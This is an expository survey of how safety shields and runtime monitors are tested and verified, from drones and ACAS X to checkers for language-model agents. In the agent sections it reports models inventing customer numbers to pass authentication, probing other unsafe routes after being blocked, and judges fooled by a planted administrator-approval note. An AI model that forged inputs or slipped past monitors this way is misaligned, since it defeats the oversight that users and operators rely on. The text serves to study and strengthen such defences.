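Suppose an engineer wants to show by testing alone that a shielded drone fails on fewer than one flight in a million. If the true failure rate were exactly p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of N flights without a failure would be (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, N must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

```
N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731
```

That is about three million flights. (The two-sided intervals used for transition probabilities would require 3.7 million.) If each flight takes 20 minutes, one drone would have to fly continuously for 114 years, or 100 drones for 14 months. If the shield fails once during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million flights. Even a shield ten times better than required, with one failure in ten million flights, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million flights.

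The flights must also resemble those in deployment, so the old count may not apply to a new policy, a changed shield or a different city. A simulator can easily run three million flights, but the result applies only to simulated flights. Brorholt and colleagues saw no failures in a million runs, which supports a failure rate of at most three in a million for a random agent and a simulated ball.

Engineers can find shield failures sooner by steering tests towards dangerous situations. These tests are not a random sample of normal use, so a test run without failures no longer gives a failure rate for normal use.

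### Searching for dangerous situations

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, guide their tests by first having a simple search program play the game, in their case *Super Mario Bros.* The program tries one action after another, backing up to try something else whenever the character dies, until it finishes the level. The points on the successful route where it had to back up are called boundary states, because the choice of move there determines whether the character dies.

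The testers then place the trained agent at each boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and let it play ten runs of 40 steps. At the boundary states themselves, the safest agent, which had only two moves, failed in 10% of tests, and the agent with the largest set of moves failed in about 38%. Starting slightly off the boundary exposed failures that starting exactly on it had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster. Agents with higher rewards usually failed less often (correlation −0.7), but reward was not a reliable substitute for testing.

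Tappler and colleagues tested agents without shields, but their method would suit shields well because the search needs no model, only an environment it can sample. If a shielded agent dies at a point from which the search escaped, a likely cause is an error in the shield's model or specification. However, the search finds dangers only along the route it takes, and testers need a simulator in which they can repeatedly place the agent next to danger.

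### Testing where decisions matter

In most states of the hot-water tank, the next action hardly matters, but when the tank is nearly full, a single wrong action may cause a flood. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use such differences between states to choose which ones to test. Given a model of the environment, they compute the probability of staying safe from each state under two assumptions: that the policy makes the best choice in every untested state, and that it makes the worst. The importance of a state is the largest difference that a single action there can make to the first probability.

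The program queries the policy for its actions in the most important states, fixes those actions in the model and recomputes both values, repeating this until the values are nearly equal. If even the worst case from some state meets the safety requirement, the policy is provably safe from that state under the model, even if the program never queried the policy there.

In a lava grid with 196 states, the program needed 33 questions to determine that the policy was safe from 145 states and unsafe from the other 51. With randomly chosen questions, it had to check almost every state. A second test used drone policies that other researchers had designed to be safe in wind. In the two strongest of five wind settings, the policies failed from 15 and 775 of 25,517 states, even though safe behaviour was possible from those states.

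For larger problems, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test 20% of each group. This made a skiing game with about 2.2 million states manageable, but it cannot prove that every decision is safe, because an unsafe one may be in the untested 80%.

Test results depend on how accurate the tester's model is. An absolute shield will pass if the tester uses the model from which it was computed, even if that model is wrong. To find errors, the tester needs a more accurate model than the shield's, such as one that has a finer grid or accounts for parts wearing out.

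### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces an error and checks whether the system stays safe. For the tank, the tester could run the shield in a simulator that includes the worn valve.

In *EAST*, Tian et al. (2026) looked for failures before deployment in AI systems that control machines, using a detailed simulated copy of each system. Of 1,600 runs with an injected fault, 699 (44%) violated a safety requirement. Another 531 encountered the intended danger and stayed safe. The other 370 never encountered it, so counting them as passes would have made the systems look safer than the evidence supported. The tests raised no false alarms in 1,600 control runs without a fault.

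Fault injection can also test the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes tests in the driving simulator CARLA that record a driving agent's actions on a clear road and replay them with an obstacle in the way, as if the agent had missed it. Each safety design is tested on the same bad driving, so any difference in outcome comes from the designs. But these tests corrupt only the agent's decisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream. A test has to corrupt the shield's inputs to reveal that failure.

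Few researchers have done this to shields. The nearest examples are the submarine test by Georgescu and colleagues and the search for the worst perception errors by Scarbro and Mangal. Both took place in simulation and tested only the kind of fault that each study's new method was built to handle.

### The collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The most thorough search for failures in a comparable system comes from aviation. The program ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace a system from the 1970s, advises airline pilots to climb, descend or hold when another aircraft comes too close. Unlike a shield, it leaves the final action to the pilot, but its designers computed it in a similar way, by solving an MDP. This produced a large table of scores from which the program reads its advice. The optimisation weighs the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which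 two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, against the nuisance of unnecessary advice.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the ACAS X table against their own model. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight, that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed, and that the pilot follows the advice with a given acceleration after a limited delay. For each type of advice, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it can never cause a near-collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover. Checking a table entry then took little arithmetic, so they could check all 648,591,384,375 grid points for nearly every type of advice.

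With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advice was potentially unsafe at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, even though better advice existed. At the other points, the advice was safe or no advice could have been proved safe.

In one case, the advice could create a danger. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. If neither pilot reacts, the horizontal gap reaches zero after about 22 seconds. By then each aircraft has moved about 1,110 feet vertically, so they have passed each other's altitude and are more than 1,000 feet apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot follows it, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, while the other descends to about 89 feet above the pilot's starting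 altitude, so they pass 67 feet apart.

The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. Other cases were marginal. In one, the table gave no advice and the aircraft later came within 99.84 feet vertically, just inside the 100-foot limit.

Many of the 15.2 billion cases are probably false alarms. The model assumes the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. The model also leaves out turns and the adjustments the program makes in flight, such as those near the ground. The check also does not cover positions between grid points, where the program interpolates and may give advice that is not the best at any neighbouring point.

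ACAS X shows that finding a rare failure may depend less on the number of tests than on having an independent standard to judge them by. A random sample of 100 points from the table would have had about a 90% chance of including a counterexample, though counterexamples would be rare in flight because aircraft seldom come so close. Jeannin and colleagues could recognise bad advice because they had derived their standard separately from the MDP behind the table. If they had tested the table against that MDP, the advice would have looked like a good compromise.

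Researchers also proposed adding a check that replaces any advice outside the proved regions whenever safe advice exists, which would act as a shield. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which uses reinforcement learning to search simulated encounters for likely failures, reports that the industry standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Unsafe advice appeared again when researchers replaced the system's table with neural networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found a network that told a pilot to climb and then immediately to descend, in a situation where this was unsafe.

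### Tests in the shield's own world

Most papers on shielding don't have an independent standard of this kind. They measure safety in the same environment that supplied the shield's model:

| Study | Where the researchers measured safety | Source of the shield's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pranger and Könighofer | Small grid worlds | Generated from the same grid worlds |
| Heck and colleagues | Models of a corridor, drones and a battery | The same models |
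| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated MDPs | Samples from the same MDPs |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated ball and voltage converter | Samples from the same simulators |

These experiments can show that an algorithm works as intended, how much the shield reduces reward and how fast it runs, but not how often the model is wrong, because the researchers either made sure it was right or took their data from the same process they test on. Pranger and Könighofer's grids also leave out the step that translates observations into model states, which is one of the parts most likely to fail in a drone that steers by camera.

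Some comparisons are also possible only in small environments. In a 2026 study, Brorholt and colleagues measured how far their learned probabilities were from the true ones. In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations as one built from the true probabilities.

A more informative benchmark would have one team build the environment and another build the shield from a written description and a limited number of samples. The violations would then include those caused by a wrong model, a misread state or an incomplete specification.

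### Tests on physical systems

Researchers have run small physical tests of shields and similar filters. Tan and colleagues flew a drone with manipulated sensors, Bohrer and colleagues ran their verified controller on commodity robots, and *Towards Safe World Models* cites a filter that its developers tested on a radio-controlled car under disturbances new to it. Such tests can expose timing and sensor problems that a simulator leaves out, but there are far too few of them to estimate how often rare failures occur.

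According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers first flight-test a collision avoidance system in a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft stay safely separated throughout. One purpose of these flights is to check whether simulation tools are accurate enough to use for encounters that are too dangerous to fly. Later, airline pilots try the mature system in normal operations, a stage that lasted nine months for the version of ACAS X meant for airliners.

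A drone maker could follow the same plan by running a few hundred supervised flights with model monitors on, correcting the simulator wherever the monitors raise an alarm, and then simulating millions of flights. The small number of real flights would still limit what the simulation can prove, because 300 flights without an alarm show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of flights contain a mismatch the monitors can detect.

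## Do the same limits apply to language-model agents?

A tank's valve opens or closes, and a drone moves in one of a few directions, so engineers can list every action before they compute a shield. They have no such list for an agent built on a language model, a program trained to produce text. Developers now connect these models to command lines, web browsers and email accounts, and the agent acts by writing text that these tools carry out. A single line can delete a folder, start another program or send a file to a stranger.

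Nobody has a transition model for a language-model agent either, since what happens next may depend on a web page or a colleague's reply. Absolute and probabilistic shields both require knowledge of the environment's safety-relevant behavior. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the environments of language-model agents structurally violate this assumption.

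Whether a command is harmful also depends on what it means. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer is routine if it goes to the user's son Bob, but the agent might instead pick a new employee called Bob, and the two commands would look much the same.

### When doing nothing is safe

Shielding is easier for language-model agents in one respect. The tank's shield has to plan ahead because the water level can reach a limit even if the agent does nothing, whereas a language-model agent that doesn't send an email has usually done no harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates, which are programs that check each action before it happens and can block it. It assumes that blocking never breaks a rule. Under that assumption, a gate needs no model of the environment and only has to check whether the proposed action,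 added to the record of past ones, would break a rule.

Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, never send one recipient more than a fixed sum per day, and send nothing after the user withdraws permission. A program can check the last two rules exactly. Deciding whether an email contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, and the person or learned model that does this will sometimes be wrong.

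Ray proves that a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can recognise from the record and the answers it receives. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because nobody can take a payment back, and blocking payments would also stop those the agent was about to confirm.

### Rules that a program can check

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For the transfer to Bob, the event is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, to take a prescribed action or to have the model reconsider. A short program tests each condition and serves as the abstraction, because it reduces an open-ended action to a yes or a no.

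Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules by hand. Given risky instructions from a benchmark, a coding agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Reviewers judged about a sixth of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. A simulated household robot carried out no hazardous tasks under the rules, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in these same benchmarks, so the results mostly show that the rule language can express those risks.

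OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a tenth of the cases. For the robot, 96% of the cases these rules flagged were risky, but the rules missed 29% of the risky cases. One rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another did not flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. For a self-driving car, o1 wrote a rule that stops the car abruptly whenever an obstacle comes within five metres. People make the same kinds of mistakes when they write specifications.

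### Running the command first

A rule that searches a command for the word "delete" can miss a script that assembles the same command from pieces. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, therefore look at what a command does instead of how it reads. Their system, built mostly at Google DeepMind, handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so the real files stay unchanged, and holds back any network requests.
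2. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into a few abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. It checks these actions against a policy and against labels that mark files as public or sensitive.
4. If the policy permits every action, it keeps the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

A copied file takes on the label of its source, or that of its new folder if that is stricter. The table follows an agent that may upload status reports but must not leak a company's inventory:

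| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, so a filter that reads only the text would have to treat them alike.

Recorded calls don't show which data went where inside a program. If a script reads one file and writes another, the system treats data as having passed between them. Erring only on the side of caution keeps the abstraction sound but causes occasional false alarms. Sistla and colleagues wrote one policy for all tasks and used Lean, a proof-checking language, to prove properties such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file".

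On two benchmarks with 344 attacks in total, the system blocked every attack within its scope and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Even if all 344 attacks had been in scope, that record would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. The scope excludes activity that the tracing doesn't cover, such as database queries, although the system can block these outright. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as getting an agent to put a wrong figure into a financial report. Somebody must also label the files correctly, because the agent can upload an unlabelled backup of the inventory if one exists.

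### Rules about the order of steps

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, deal with company procedures. One airline rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it:

```
∀ c : Cancel.  ∃ c′ : NoFlown.   c′ ≺ c  ∧  c′.id = c.id  ∧  c′.result = true
```

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that checked the same reservation and returned "true". Each tool also has a contract that states what it requires and what it returns. These contracts are the closest thing to a transition model.

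A language model drafts the rules and contracts from the company's documents, and people correct them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. For each task, the model then writes a plan, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and none gets stuck. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call again and blocks any that would break a rule. The plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

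With verified plans and a monitor, no run broke a rule across 207 tasks and four language models. With AgentSpec, between 47% and 93% of runs followed the rules, depending on the benchmark and the model. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56% with the best alternative. No model completed more than 19% of the long office tasks. The monitor accounts for the absence of violations. With verified plans alone, one model committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks and another committed 22, because the agents could depart from their plans.

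He, Desai and colleagues counted violations against the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor will always have zero violations. They also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A company would have to find such mistakes while the agent was in use.

If a tool returns something that its contract rules out, the monitor ends the run. In the equivalent situation, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues permits every action. The monitor can end the run because a reservation doesn't change while the agent waits.

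Agents may also supply false inputs to the checks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models invent customer numbers to get past authentication and look for other unsafe routes after being blocked. A rule can exclude invented values by requiring that a value come from an earlier tool result. However, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules that use more of the record also depend on text that an attacker can write into it.

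### Predicting what the agent will do

Once a household robot has turned on the stove and left the kitchen to fetch a parcel, blocking its actions no longer helps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, uses this example to argue that a monitor needs to predict danger so that it can act earlier.

Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs pass from one state to another. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 moves out of the starting state (about 17%) led to "stove on". Before each step, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If that probability is below a threshold θ, it stops the robot or adds a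 warning to the text that the robot's language model reads.

The result is a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no actions. An MDP describes what each action would do, so a shield built on one works for any agent. The chain describes what this agent tended to do in the recorded runs, so replacing the agent's language model could immediately make the chain inaccurate.

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
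|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the robot, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the robot, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the robot, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With warnings, the robot keeps most of its usefulness, but it can ignore them. In a driving simulator, a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms, but in one of the seven scenarios its warnings came an average of only 0.01 seconds before the violation. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of safe drives.

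Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. For the household robot, this takes between 530 and 100,000 runs, but they used 30 per task. The proof also assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state, so it doesn't cover cases where the facts that define that state are badly chosen.

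### When another model is the judge

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) still checks actions against logical formulas, but leaves much of the rest to language models. GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as a company handbook and writes them in LTL, and experts may correct them. When the agent acts, language models and other tools judge whether each statement in the relevant rules is true, and a program then checks the formulas exactly. The result can still be wrong because those judgements may be wrong.

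Because some extracted rules may also be wrong, Chen and colleagues give each a weight learned from examples. The system compares the situation with the action and without it. The probability of each is proportional to

```
exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold)
```

and the system permits the action if the probability with it, minus the probability without it, is at least ε. Suppose ε is −0.2 and the action breaks one rule. If that rule's weight is 2, the probabilities are 12% and 88%, and the system blocks the action. If the weight is 0.2, they are 45% and 55%, and the system permits it. A rule with a low weight is therefore only a suggestion.

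On its developers' own benchmark of web tasks, the system classified about 91% of cases correctly and raised false alarms in 4.8%. When it advised an agent during live tasks on GitLab, a site for managing code, the share of successful runs that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51%. Despite this large gain, about half of the successful runs still broke the policy.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the learned judge in its coding agent, a language model that reviews risky commands before they run. The judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so neither the agent's explanations nor text on a web page can persuade it to approve a command. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic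 examined, the judge had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes isn't consent to overwrite the project's history.

The risk of missing a dangerous action adds up over a long session, as small risks do over a drone's flight. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous and the judge misses 17% of dangerous actions, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 independent actions is about 16%.

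Ray used conformal prediction to limit the miss rate of 23 judges to 5%, and every judge then blocked everything. The test had only 35 violations, and the half used for calibration fell short of the 19 or more that a 5% limit needs. In a separate test, 11 judges read text to which Ray had added a short note claiming an administrator's approval. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them.

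Asking a person instead of the judge may be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the judge caught 89%. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers might have paid more attention if they had been working on their own projects, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

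The table sets out what each system puts in place of a shield's inputs:

| System | In place of the model | Who writes the rules | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Small programs that test conditions | Engineers or a language model | Each rule runs as written |
| Tether | Actions traced in a trial run | Engineers, who also label files | Proofs about the data flows it traces |
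| Soteria | Tool contracts | A language model, then people | No call breaks a written rule |
| ProbGuard | Markov chain from recorded runs | Experts mark unsafe states | A statistical bound, given enough runs |
| ShieldAgent | Language models' answers | GPT-4o, with optional review | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A language model's reading of the session | Anthropic, with additions by users | None, only measured error rates |

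### Could guarantees cover AI in general?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) aims to extend guarantees of this kind to AI systems generally. It calls a system guaranteed safe if a verifier shows that the system satisfies a safety specification with respect to a world model, either outright or with a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model plays the same role as a shield's abstraction. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible effects.

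In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) replies that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive a strong guarantee. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about proposals that depend on predicting biology, since scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

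Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model detailed enough for the specification and the setting, rather than a complete one. The tank example supports them, because its shield uses a limit on the inflow and no fluid dynamics. Engineers can justify that limit from the width of the pipe, but nobody has a comparable limit on what a new molecule does in the body or what a reader does after a persuasive email. A model that allowed for every unknown effect would allow harm after almost any action, so the shield would block nearly everything. The objection is therefore strongest where no such limits are known, and much weaker for software, which people built to follow exact rules.

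Steve Omohundro, in a reply to Dickson, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points and accepts that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of real obstacles. Omohundro expects this to change because society will face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems will become more mathematically sophisticated. For self-driving cars, Omohundro wants a formal model at every level, from the chips up to the vehicle's effects on society, and certificates that a machine can check.

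The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison partly supports the critics. Drug makers get their figures from trials, without a complete model of the body, and those figures hold only for patients and doses like the ones in the trials.

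### What stronger provers change

Automated proving has improved greatly since 2024, and AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. This weakens the objection that formal methods take too much expert time. In the *Soteria* tests, even the small model GPT-5.4-mini wrote plans that passed verification within eight retries in 65 of 68 cases when it could reuse parts that had already passed. When it had to write each plan in one piece, 38 of 60 passed. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate written policies into formal ones. On a medical benchmark, the result covered substantially more of the policy text than earlier hand-coded rules.

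Better provers should also help indirectly with models, because a prover that can handle a larger model lets the designer keep more detail and make fewer cautious assumptions. But a proof assumes the model is correct, so the worn valve could still flood the tank even with a stronger prover.

There are also questions that no prover can answer in every case. Ray shows that if a rule language includes two counters that can go up and down, no program can decide for every set of rules whether those rules forbid anything. Languages whose counters can only increase towards a limit, such as a daily cap on payments, avoid this problem. Before anything can be proved about a rule such as "never email personal information", somebody has to define personal information precisely enough to use the definition in a proof.
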